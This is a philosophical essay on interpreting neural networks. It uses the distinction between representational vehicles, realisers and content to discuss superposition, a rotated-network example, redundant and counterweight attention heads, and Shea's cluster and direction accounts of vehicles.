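# Representational vehicles and physical realisers in the interpretation of neural networks

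## Content, vehicle and realiser in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are set by a training procedure, not by a person. The procedure adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs are correct. Engineers can therefore build a working network without knowing how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this, and its mechanistic branch looks for the parts and processes inside a trained network that produce its outputs.

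Suppose a language model receives a question in French and replies in French. A researcher might explain this by saying that some internal state of the model represented the text as French and steered the reply, or by listing the neurons and weights involved, with their values. Philosophers of mind call an internal state that carries a content a *vehicle* of representation, and they call the lower-level state that fills the vehicle's role on a given occasion its *realiser*. Many of them have argued that psychology can explain behaviour in terms of vehicles before neuroscience has described the realisers.

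It is less clear whether that argument holds for artificial networks, partly because researchers can study them in ways that neuroscientists cannot study brains. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that researchers can record and alter a network's activity as finely as they like, limited only by computing resources. Since researchers can observe the realisers, they need a principled reason to leave them out and can no longer appeal to ignorance.

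### Inside a network

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron is a small calculation. It takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by its own *weight*, and adds up the products. In many layers, the neuron then applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron's output is called its *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the network's input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from which later layers take their inputs.

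If a layer has two neurons with activations 0.3 and 0.9, we can picture its state as the point (0.3, 0.9) on a plane. A layer with a thousand neurons needs a thousand dimensions, and the space of all its possible states is its *activation space*. A direction in this space is a pattern of activity in fixed proportions, such as both neurons rising by equal amounts. We find how far a state extends along a direction of length one by multiplying each activation by the direction's matching entry and adding the products. A neuron in the next layer likewise multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the products, so its weights define a direction to which it is sensitive.

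Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, concedes that in one sense the architecture, the weights and the fixed function are all there is to know about a network, since they determine how it will respond to any input. But he finds this description too specific to explain success. Networks of the same design, trained on the same samples for the same task, usually end up with quite different weights, depending on their random starting values and the order of the samples. A list of weights will therefore not show any common reason for their success.

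Individual neurons would make convenient units for a more general description, and early studies of image classifiers suggested that some neurons respond to one thing each, such as red or a vertical edge. Many others respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer encodes many more properties of its inputs than it has neurons. A thousand-dimensional space has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If each property has one of these directions, the properties interfere only slightly as long as few are present at once, and each neuron helps encode many of them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that neurons with mixed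 responses can arise even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own.

Researchers who accept the hypothesis often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activations of the network under study. Its encoder converts a layer's activation vector h into a much longer list of coefficients z. Its decoder D then approximately rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with one direction for each coefficient. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector and the second is the total size of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, so each activation vector is rebuilt from only a few directions. Researchers then collect the texts on which a given direction is most active and infer what it stands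 for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Position* that this method finds a sparse set of directions that rebuilds the training data well, but doesn't prove that it is the only such set.

Researchers intervene on a part of the network to learn whether it affects the output. In *ablation*, they set the part's activation to zero, or to some other uninformative value, and see how the output changes. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input but replace the part's activation with the one from a run on another input.

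### Ink, line and river

A blue line on a walker's map stands for a river. The content is that a river runs along this course, the vehicle is the blue line, and the realiser is the ink on this particular sheet of paper. Another copy, from another printer, has different ink on different paper, and a phone that displays the map has lit pixels instead of ink. The walker is guided by the line's colour and course, and so uses all three maps in the same way, which means that one vehicle has three realisers.

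Now take a map from a different publisher, on which rivers are green. Its content is the same, but a walker using the blue map's legend would mistake the green line for something else, perhaps a footpath. This time the vehicle seems to have changed. Whether a difference changes the vehicle depends on how the map's user responds to it, so chemical analysis of the ink could not settle the question. The content can also be false. If the river has shifted since the survey, both maps misrepresent it, even though their ink and lines have not changed.

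In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction between vehicle and content to neural networks. They define a vehicle as an internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity that has the function of encoding a content and that interacts causally with other vehicles to generate the system's behaviour. The content is the task-relevant external condition that the vehicle represents. In the language model, the content might be that the text is French, and the vehicle might be activity along a certain direction in a layer's activation space. The realiser would be the particular activations and weights that make up that activity on a given occasion.

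Contents alone would not be enough to explain behaviour. Lois Lane's concepts of Superman and Clark Kent refer to the same man, yet they lead her to behave differently towards him. *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* uses this case to show that psychologists need vehicles too, because two vehicles can share a content and still have different effects. According to the article, a vehicle is defined by the non-semantic properties to which the system's mechanisms are sensitive. For the map, these would be the colour and course of the line.

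People in machine learning often use "representation" more loosely than this, for any intermediate pattern of activation. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of the concept across philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, uses the neutral phrase "internal state" for patterns that may or may not qualify as representations. This caution is useful because a layer will have some activation whenever the text is French, and that activation may well differ from the one for English. Geiger and colleagues count it as a vehicle of the content "French" only if the system also uses the information in performing its task and the state can misrepresent the text's language.

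### Two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers rarely use the term "vehicle". They use "feature" for both vehicles and content. Williams and colleagues find the word applied to internal components, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and to properties of an input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment.

A single paper may use "feature" both for something inside a network and for what the network represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that recommends the philosophers' distinction to interpretability researchers, collects examples from two of the field's best-known works. In their 2020 paper on circuits in image classifiers, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside a network. They also wrote of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features,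 including heads", where the features are outside the network. Elhage and colleagues, whose 2022 paper set out the superposition hypothesis, mostly treat features as properties of the input that neurons respond to, but in places identify them with directions in activation space.

Papers still use "feature" both for what a network represents and for the internal state that represents it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction along which the layer encodes it a "feature vector". Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Joshi and colleagues define it as a subspace, and treat whether the subspace means anything as a separate empirical question. Each definition is clear on its own,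 but a claim made under one can be misread under another. "These two models share a feature" may mean that both represent French, or that both do so with the same kind of internal state, and the first doesn't imply the second.

Using separate words for content and vehicle also keeps two lines of research distinct. Researchers can study contents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, or vehicles, such as whether it does so with single neurons or other directions, and in which layer. A commenter under *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* thought the ambiguity of "feature" between the two was comparatively harmless, and worried more about confusing features that researchers find by their local statistics with features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. That may be the subtler confusion, but both kinds are features in the internal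 sense, so one has to fix that sense before describing the confusion. The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to reserve "feature" for the candidate vehicle (a neuron, a direction or a dictionary element) and to call what it stands for the *represented property*.

### Two networks that differ by a rotation

A small example shows how hard it can be to say when two networks have the same vehicle. Networks A and B each have a hidden layer of two neurons, and each detects whether a text is French. In A, the hidden state is (1, 0) for French text and (0, 1) for English text. A single neuron in the next layer takes this state as input, with weights (1, 0). It outputs 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for French and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for English.

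Network B is A with the hidden layer rotated by 45 degrees. Its state for French is (0.71, 0.71), its state for English is (−0.71, 0.71), and its reading weights are (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 stands for 1/√2. The output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for French and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for English, the same as in A. Let R be the rotation, h a hidden state in A and w A's reading weights. B has Rh and Rw in place of h and w, and because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, Rw · Rh = w · h for every possible h.

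| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for French | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Hidden state for English | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Reading weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Output for French, English | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Output with first neuron at zero | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Output with second neuron at zero | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |

Yet no neuron in B behaves like a neuron in A. In A, one neuron is active only for French and the other only for English. In B, the second neuron has the same activation for both languages, and the first neuron's activation is French *minus* English. The first neuron is therefore at zero for a text that is half French and half English, (0.5, 0.5) in A, and for a text in neither language, (0, 0) in A. Ablation also shows the difference. When the first neuron is set to zero, A outputs 0 for French and its output for English is unchanged, while B outputs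 0.5 for both. Patching the first neuron does not separate the networks, because copying its French value into a run on English text moves the output from 0 to 1 in both. A researcher who compared the networks neuron by neuron would conclude that they work differently, but one who removed all activity along the direction of the reading weights would get the same result from both, an output of 0 for each language.

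A and B presumably have the same content, so whether they contain the same representation depends on the vehicle. If the units are neurons, the vehicles differ, because A has a neuron for French and B does not. If the units are whatever the next layer responds to, each network has a direction that is active for French and determines the output, so A and B can be said to have the same vehicle in two realisations. Shea would take the second view. He proposes that the vehicles in a hidden layer are clusters of nearby points in its activation space, so that networks with different weights can share vehicles. A rotation preserves these clusters because it doesn't change the distances between points.

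The states are not interchangeable, however. If B's reading weights are applied to A's hidden states, French and English both come out at 0.71, so B's next layer could not distinguish them. Each state plays its role in its own network but would not play it in the other. As in the green river example, a map works with its own legend but misleads when read with another map's. Whether this makes A's state and B's state different vehicles depends on whether the criterion is defined by each network's own mechanisms or by a standard common to both.

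Trained networks pose the same problem. Geiger and colleagues describe one that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects exhibit the same relation. The correct answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Researchers looked for sets of neurons in the hidden layer that carried those intermediate results but found none. After rotating the layer's activation space, they found the results, and intervening on them had the effects that the algorithm predicts. The network is related to the simple algorithm roughly as B is to A.

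Barez and colleagues explain that the neurons' own axes have a special standing in some parts of a network but not in others. Nothing in the residual stream of a transformer singles out particular axes. But transformers also contain blocks in which a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and there a rotation alters the computation. Suppose ReLU acted on the hidden states of A and B before they reached the next layer. A's states have no negative entries, so they would pass through unchanged. B's English state would become (0, 0.71), and B would output 0.5 for English instead of 0. In such a layer, individual neurons are much more plausible candidates for the units that matter.

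### What realises a neuron?

The neurons have so far been the realisers, but they are themselves mathematical items rather than physical ones. Each is a rule for producing one number from others. The machine physically contains charges and voltages, and chips with quite different circuits can run the same network. The activation 0.71 may take up sixteen bits on one machine and thirty-two on another. Relative to the hardware, then, a neuron is a role filled by states of the chip.

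The example from which philosophers took the idea of realisation has the same structure. In 1960 Hilary Putnam compared the relation between mind and brain to the relation between a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and the device that runs it. Philosophers later said that Turing machines realise mental states, but as Wilson and Craver observe in *Realization* (2006), a Turing machine is defined purely by its function and so needs a realiser of its own. In biology the chains of realisers are longer. The joint activity of ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane realises the cell's electrical pulse, and each channel is itself a protein with working parts. Williams and colleagues see this as a reason to stop looking for one privileged level in neural networks too. We can ask how any component's activity works, the answer describes a mechanism one level down, and no level is uniquely the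 mechanism.

"Realiser", then, is a relative term, like "parent". Most disputes in interpretability concern two computational levels, with directions or dictionary elements above and activations and weights below. Both levels belong to the software, so someone who insists on neurons is no closer to physics than someone who insists on directions, except in the unusual case where the hardware itself makes a difference, for example because two chips round numbers differently. This makes the debate different from the old one in psychology, where ignoring neurons meant leaving out biology. A researcher who describes network B by its directions is choosing one mathematical description over another, and in that example anyone can convert either description into the other without loss.

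### Three questions

To individuate the units, one has to specify which differences between internal states make for different vehicles, and then which parts of a real network meet that criterion. Neurons and directions are the obvious candidates, but A and B show that using neurons can lead to the opposite conclusion from using directions, even for the same pair of systems.

An explanation in terms of vehicles is autonomous if it can leave out lower-level detail without losing anything that matters for its purpose. Philosophers of psychology have defended such autonomy largely on the grounds that many different realisers can fill one role. Researchers can also test whether it carries over to a neural network by holding the supposed vehicle fixed, varying the underlying activations and checking whether the output changes.

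Grouping different realisers under one kind does harm when their differences affect what we want to predict. Wilson and Craver use the example of mousetraps, where a spring trap, a balance cage and a pit all realise the same kind because they all catch mice. "Mousetraps" may be enough to explain why a barn has no mice, but it won't help anyone predict which traps fail when the barn floods. Two spring traps painted different colours hardly count as two ways of catching a mouse. The rotation that separates A from B seems just as superficial as long as the next layer reads the hidden state directly. If a ReLU comes in between, the rotation makes B a different realiser, and anyone who had grouped the two networks together because they both "represent French" would be wrong about what B does with English.

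## When two states count as the same vehicle

Whether two networks share a vehicle depends on the rule for counting their states as the same. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* ("connectionist systems" is an older term for neural networks), Shea (2007) bases the rule on what the system does with the states. Two states are the same vehicle if they are "importantly alike for internal processing", however much they differ physically. The philosopher Zoe Drayson adopts this rule in *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* and argues that it limits what vehicles can explain.

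In a digital chip, a wire at 0.2 volts and a wire at 0.4 volts both carry a 0, because the rest of the circuit responds to them in the same way. A wire at 3 volts carries a 1. Neural networks rarely have such clean thresholds. A slightly larger activation usually has a slightly larger effect on the next layer, so two states have to count as the same vehicle when their effects are similar enough, even if they aren't identical. Shea's clusters of nearby points are one way to decide which states to group together.

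### Why content is not enough

Typing representations by what they are about would merge Lois Lane's concepts of Superman and Clark Kent. It would also merge the two concepts of someone who calls Venus "Hesperus" in the evening and "Phosphorus" in the morning without knowing that they are one planet. She may get up before dawn to see Phosphorus but take no interest in news about Hesperus.

Gottlob Frege dealt with such cases by giving each name a sense, a way of presenting the thing it refers to. Drayson explains that psychologists who want to account for meaning in terms of causes and functions cannot do this, because a sense is itself a kind of meaning. They can appeal to vehicles instead. If one internal state for Venus connects to plans for the early morning and another to memories of the evening sky, the system processes them differently, which explains the difference in behaviour.

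Content can also differ while the vehicle stays the same. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Oscar, on Earth, thinks about water, while his double on that planet thinks about the other liquid. Their thoughts have different referents but guide each of them to a drink in the same way, so under the same-treatment rule they are one vehicle with two contents. Jerry Fodor held that a difference in either form or content makes a different vehicle, so he would count two. Under his rule, researchers would have to settle what a direction in a neural network represents before they could say whether two networks share it.

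The same-treatment rule is also limited, because it doesn't specify which processing matters. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, imagines a device that takes two sets of shapes as input, say two shapes with a total area of 8 and three shapes with a total area of 6. The device cuts each shape in the first set into three pieces and each shape in the second into two, giving six pieces from each set, and then merges the pieces in pairs. The output is six shapes with a total area of 14. The device has both multiplied the numbers of shapes (2 × 3 = 6) and added their areas (8 + 6 = 14).

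If a school uses the device to teach multiplication, a large shape and a small one are the same vehicle, since each counts as one. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns need, the two shapes are different vehicles, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Shea concludes that vehicles must correspond to real internal differences, but that the task partly determines which differences count.

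### Rupert on the number of vehicles

In *Embodiment, Consciousness, and the Massively Representational Mind*, Rupert (2011) argues that the brain has many vehicles with the same content, and that the number active at once helps explain behaviour. Having more active can make a response faster or more accurate, and may determine whether a person can respond at all.

One of Rupert's cases comes from experiments on touch. A person's arm is placed inside an enclosure, where a device presses one or two points against it. When the two points are close together, people feel only one. If they can see the arm through a window, but not the points, they can tell the points apart at smaller distances, and magnifying the arm strengthens the effect. Seeing another object in the arm's place doesn't help, so attention to the location can't be the whole explanation. Rupert's explanation is that seeing the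 arm activates a further representation of the same patch of skin, which works together with the tactile one.

He also appeals to the control of movement. When the brain sends a command to reach for something, it sends a copy, called the *efference copy*, to another area. That area simulates the result and compares it with the goal, and if they don't match, the brain can correct the movement. The command and its copy represent the same action, and having both makes the movement more accurate.

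In the third case, Moutoussis and Zeki (2002) showed people a differently coloured image of a face in each eye. The colours cancelled out, so people reported seeing only a uniform field of colour. Brain scans still showed activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces. Rupert suggests that this region contains many clusters of neurons that represent the same face, that fewer of them are active when people don't consciously see it, and that people are more likely to report a face when more clusters are active.

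Rupert considers the objection that the units are just many realisers of one representation. He replies that "this person is representing a face" is equally true whether one realiser is active or twenty-five, so if the number affects behaviour, a psychology that mentions only contents will leave out that difference. He concludes that the units are vehicles, because the number active helps explain behaviour within psychology, whereas mere realisers belong to a lower-level science.

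### Drayson's dilemma

Drayson replies that if the states are distinct vehicles, their number can't explain their effect. By the same-treatment rule, two states are distinct vehicles only if the system processes them differently. If an effect depends on how many states are active, replacing one state with another wouldn't change it. The system then treats the states alike, so they are realisers of one vehicle. If swapping them would change the effect, it is explained by their different roles rather than their number.

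She applies this to Rupert's cases by imagining substitutions. If touch improved just because a second representation was active, an auditory representation should help as much as a visual one. If a reach improved just because it was represented twice, a memory of making the same movement should help as much as the efference copy. She thinks it unlikely that either substitute would help as much. The face clusters are better candidates for an effect of number, but only because nothing in the data suggests that the brain treats them differently. For the same reason, nothing suggests that they are distinct vehicles.

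Rupert could reject the same-treatment rule. He rules out telling vehicles apart by content alone but doesn't say what distinguishes them, and he might count two groups of neurons as two vehicles because they are in different places. But every realiser has a location, so this would make all realisers vehicles and eliminate his own distinction between vehicles and realisers.

The substitutions also need care, because Rupert's claim covers only states that share a content and contribute to the behaviour. If a memory of reaching doesn't improve the reach, he can reply that the memory doesn't feed into the control of the movement. But if a state must have the right connections to count, those connections are part of the explanation.

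I think Drayson's argument is weakest in assuming that two states are either interchangeable or not, regardless of the process. Members of a committee are interchangeable when someone counts their votes, even though one is the treasurer and another takes the minutes. Two states could likewise be interchangeable for one process and have different effects on another. Drayson can answer that the count still doesn't depend on whatever makes the states distinct. That seems right, but it narrows her conclusion to the claim that no effect depends on the number of states that are distinct vehicles for the process that produces it. An effect may still depend on the number of states that are distinct for other processes.

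The number of states and the differences between them can also both matter. Suppose a system averages n estimates of where something touched the skin, each with an independent error of variance σ². The average has variance σ²/n, so four estimates halve the typical error. Four copies of one estimate would bring no improvement, because they would share its error. The estimates have to come from different sources, even though the averaging step treats them all alike. Drayson would be right that they are not distinct vehicles for that step, and Rupert that their number explains the accuracy.

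If this is correct, Rupert is wrong to infer that the units must be distinct vehicles because their number matters to psychology. Psychologists could count instances of one kind of state instead. Drayson offers him a similar option, based on the distinction between *types* and *tokens*, as when the word "the" occurs many times on a page. She suggests that representations outside conscious thought, such as those in early vision, may not give rise to cases like Hesperus and Phosphorus. If so, psychologists could type them by content alone, and several states with the same content would be tokens of one type. They would be neither distinct vehicles nor realisers of one vehicle, since realisers fill a functional role and typing by content doesn't depend on roles. Their number could then explain behaviour, though she leaves open whether the explanation would belong to psychology.

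She also leaves open whether such cases arise outside thought, and one of Rupert's other examples suggests that they do. In a widely discussed theory of vision, one stream of processing recognises objects while another guides movement towards them. Both streams may represent the same cup, perhaps in different formats for different uses. If psychologists classified these states by content alone, they would miss the difference between recognising the cup and reaching for it. The same problem could arise in a neural network if two directions represented "French" but different later layers used each one.

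### Redundant heads

The following example applies this dispute to redundancy in artificial networks, which neither Rupert nor Drayson does. *Attention heads* are the parts of a transformer that gather information from other positions in the text and add the result to the residual stream. Suppose five heads each write 0.3 along the same direction, and the next step responds if the total is at least 1.0. The total is 1.5 with all five heads, 1.2 with any four, and 0.9 with any three, so any four heads are enough to produce the response.

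The next step responds only to the total, so it would do the same if two heads wrote 0.6 each or if one head wrote 1.2 alone. By the same-treatment rule, the heads jointly produce one vehicle rather than five. That vehicle is activity along the direction, and it has a magnitude. Rupert proposed that the strength of activity in the face area might really be a number of representations. Here, the number of heads affects the response only through the magnitude, which makes this a clearer case for Drayson than any of Rupert's.

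The number of heads does explain why the network survives damage. If one head wrote the whole 1.5, removing it would eliminate the response, but with five heads the network can lose any one of them and still respond. The heads may also write different things along other directions, in which case they would be interchangeable for this step but not for the rest of the network.

Now suppose that the fifth head writes nothing while the other four are working, and writes 0.3 only if one of them fails. If a researcher removes one of the four, the total drops from 1.2 to 0.9, and the fifth head then restores it to 1.2. Under the same-treatment rule, the next step receives the same vehicle as before, at the same magnitude, but the backup is not interchangeable with a main head because different conditions make it active. Recovery therefore depends on the heads' different roles as well as their number.

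To see whether heads are redundant, researchers can remove them separately and then together. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, with two heads that attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. Early in training, removing both heads did much more damage to their layer's representations than removing either alone. By the end, removing one particular head did nearly as much damage as removing both. The early result could mean that each head compensated for the loss of the other, or just that each made its own contribution. The heads' relative contributions changed during training, so two heads may be interchangeable at only some stages of it.

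Larger models raise a similar question about *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what came after it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain on repeated text, depending on the model. The remaining heads might have been equal contributors, backups, or heads that already produced most of the gain, and we cannot tell which from the percentage alone.

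### Backups or counterweights?

Wang and colleagues (2023) found the best-known backup heads while studying how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, performs *indirect-object identification*. In this task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Certain heads attend to "Mary" and raise its *logit*, the score that determines how likely the model is to produce a word. When the researchers removed these heads, others, called "backup name movers", partly compensated by raising the logit instead. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a related response to damage as the "Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda (2024) concluded that such self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

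These names suggest spare parts that switch on after damage, but a head can appear to compensate for damage without switching on. Suppose a main head adds 1.0 to the score for "Mary", and a later head always subtracts a fifth of whatever the main head adds, so the score is 0.8. If a researcher removes the main head, the later head subtracts nothing, and the score falls by 0.8 rather than 1.0. The later head seems to have contributed an extra 0.2, although it is following the same rule as before.

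Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that most self-repair works like this. Researchers can't tell a spare from such a *counterweight* by removing a component completely, so they weakened the signal in steps. In the main task, language models judged statements true or false, and the statements came in pairs that differed in a single attribute. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to values between those for the true and the false statement. At strength λ = 1 the neurons kept their normal value, at λ = 0 they were halfway between the two, and at λ = −1 they had the value from the other statement.

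A spare part would do nothing until the signal had weakened enough, and then come into action. Instead, the contribution E of a typical later component followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at λ = 0, and the slope γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. In the example with "Mary", if λ = 0 stands for no signal, own is 0 and γ is −0.2. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, meaning that their slope was negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted contributions at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their effect on words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They also accept that another smooth curve might fit just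 as well. For indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate several sources of repair on the same task. They measure the margin between the logits of the correct name and the other name. If D is the direct contribution of the heads they remove, the margin falls by

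H = D − R − B − N

where R is the suppression that other heads stop applying, B is the net increase from all remaining components, and N comes from a final rescaling of the model's state. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of this and the remaining components 0.51. When the researchers removed twenty heads or more, the remaining components supplied at least twice as much as released suppression.

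So the suppressing heads they identified account for only part of the repair. This doesn't show that the rest comes from spares. B measures only the change between an intact run and one with the heads removed, so some of the rest could come from counterweights that the researchers had not classified as suppressing heads. To find out, someone would have to vary the signal in GPT-2 XL by degrees, as Ahmad and colleagues did in other models.

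Gupta and colleagues also compared models of different sizes after removing the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, from each:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair by the rest of the network | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the margin | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression before any damage | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

The smaller model does slightly better without these heads. This would be hard to explain if the heads were interchangeable contributors to a sum, since removing some should lower the sum. It is easier to explain if the model was already heavily suppressing the correct answer and stopped when the signal weakened.

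This result also complicates the one for induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* attributes the very small losses in its larger GPT-2 models to compensation, whereas Gupta and colleagues find less compensation in larger models. The studies use different tasks and models, and they also compare models differently. One study removes the same number of heads from each model, while the other removes the same direct contribution. The losses in the larger GPT-2 models may be small simply because five heads do a smaller share of the work in a larger model.

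A counterweight responds to the main heads' signal and pushes the output the other way. It could not take a main head's place, so it is not another realiser of the vehicle it opposes. A network can therefore keep working after losing some heads even if no other heads are interchangeable with them. A better test of interchangeability would be to replace one head's output with another's in an undamaged network and see whether later processing stays the same.

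## Which parts of a network could be vehicles

To test whether two states are interchangeable, a researcher must first pick out the states. One can divide a layer's activity into neurons, groups of nearby points, directions or more complicated shapes, and each division gives a different list of candidate vehicles. Shea sets four requirements for choosing between them. A good candidate should

1. abstract from particular weights and patterns of activation,
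2. capture a property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task,
3. be something that other networks trained on the same task could share, and
4. help to explain why the network also gives correct answers to inputs outside its training set.

The more abstract a description of a network is, the less of its mechanism it tends to capture. A list of every weight captures the mechanism completely but with no abstraction, while "It recognises French" omits everything inside the network.

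The requirement about new inputs is a reply to sceptics who think a network merely has enough adjustable weights to fit its training examples. If they were right, networks should fail on unfamiliar inputs, yet many succeed. Shea also retells a story of failure that the researchers involved never published. They trained a network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs without tanks, and it did badly on a new batch. In the training set, all the tank photographs were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. Explaining both the early success and the later failure requires saying which property of the photographs the network was tracking.

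### Single neurons

In a classifier, each output neuron stands for one class because the people who train the classifier assign it that class. Many researchers assume that each hidden neuron likewise represents one property, however complicated, and that a pattern across the layer represents a combination of these properties, weighted by the neurons' activations. Shea calls this the *microfeatural assumption*.

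Neurons that respond to unrelated things are a problem for the view that individual neurons are vehicles. Suppose a neuron is active for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. Its content would have to be "cat's face or front of a car", but the network may still label cats and cars correctly, because other neurons differ between the two cases. The next layer responds to the whole pattern of activity, so the neuron's own content contributes little to explaining the correct labels.

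The microfeatural assumption also makes content depend on the size of the layer. Adding a neuron gives every pattern another component and so changes its content. Two networks with hidden layers of different sizes could then hardly ever share a representation, even if they solved the same task equally well. Shea's most striking objection is that the assumption would give contents to the states of an untrained network. Even with random weights, every hidden neuron has some inputs that activate it, and one could describe what those inputs have in common. A defender could answer that a neuron has a content only if its activity contributes to correct outputs. That restriction seems reasonable, but it makes content depend on how the network uses the neuron, and there is then no reason to consider only neurons as vehicles.

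Single neurons can still be vehicles in layers where a function such as ReLU privileges their axes. Shea also allows for this, since his candidate vehicles roughly align with individual neurons in some networks.

### Clusters of nearby states

His candidates are clusters in activation space. To find them, a researcher trains the network until it classifies most of the training inputs correctly, then fixes the weights, presents the inputs again and records the hidden layer's state for each. The researcher sets aside the inputs that the network still misclassifies, measures the distance between every pair of remaining states, and groups those that are close to one another and far from the rest.

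In 1987, Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed the hidden states of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. They paired each hidden state with its nearest neighbour, then paired the pairs, and so on, to build a tree of similarities. The tree separated vowels from consonants, with finer phonetic types on the lower branches. Shea points out that the network's outputs did not mark the distinction between vowels and consonants. The hidden layer had made an intermediate classification that was useful for finding the right sound.

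Distance matters because two states that are close enough together produce nearly the same sums in the next layer. If the states differ by δ, the sums computed by a neuron with weights w differ by w · δ, whose size is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. For example, with weights (1, −1), the states (0.50, 0.40) and (0.52, 0.41) give sums of 0.10 and 0.11.

States that the network treats alike need not be close together. The state (3.50, 3.40) is far from (0.50, 0.40), but both give 0.10 because the neuron responds only to the difference between its two inputs. Shea accepts that a network can draw distant states together, but he defends proximity as the only thing that ensures similar treatment whatever the weights. However, a trained network has particular weights, and the same-treatment rule concerns what that network does with its states. Shea suggests a refinement that takes account of this, *processing topography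 analysis*. Researchers would measure how much difference a small movement makes to the next layer at each point in the space, then merge clusters that the next layer treats alike and split any cluster that it treats in two ways. He presents this as a tentative addition, though it fits his own rule better than plain distance does.

Clusters help explain how a network handles new inputs. The state for an unfamiliar input often falls into an existing cluster, so the network processes it as it processed some of the training inputs. This explains why the network gives the answer it does. To explain why the answer is correct, the new input must also share a task-relevant property with the training inputs in the cluster. On Shea's account, the cluster represents this property, which must be common to the inputs that fall into the cluster, distinguish them from the inputs in other clusters, and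 bear causally or constitutively on what the outputs represent. If an input without the property falls into the cluster, the network misrepresents it.

The proposal has a radical and a modest version. In the radical version, all states in a cluster count as one vehicle, just as a range of voltages counts as a 0 in a chip. A description of the network then includes clusters but not patterns of activation. If later layers respond to a state's position within its cluster, this description loses information, and Shea would add a second, finer level of vehicles. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the patterns at the centres of the clusters, and the network's other states are combinations of these patterns.

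The modest version seems to suit language models better, because a text has many properties at once, such as being in French, polite and about cooking. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties have 2²⁰ combinations, so the radical version could need more than a million clusters, while the modest one could need only about twenty basic patterns. Shea considers a simpler case, in which some clusters are sums of others, and counts only the basic ones as primitive vehicles. He also warns that many other sets of basic patterns can usually describe the same layer. To limit the choice, he asks that most of the patterns in a set correspond to regions that the network's states occupy.

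### Directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* goes a step further and drops the clusters. It holds that a layer's state h is approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here b is a constant, each v is a fixed direction for one represented property, and each a is a number that measures how strongly that property is present in the current input. The hypothesis therefore claims that each property keeps the same direction across inputs and that different properties combine by addition. If superposition is also true, m is larger than the number of neurons, and most of the a's are zero at any one time. A strong version of the hypothesis covers everything a network represents, while a weaker version covers much of it.

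Directions suit properties that come in degrees. A text with a few French phrases can lie a short way along the direction for French, and an entirely French text much further along it. If the vehicles were clusters, researchers would have to choose where one ends and the next begins.

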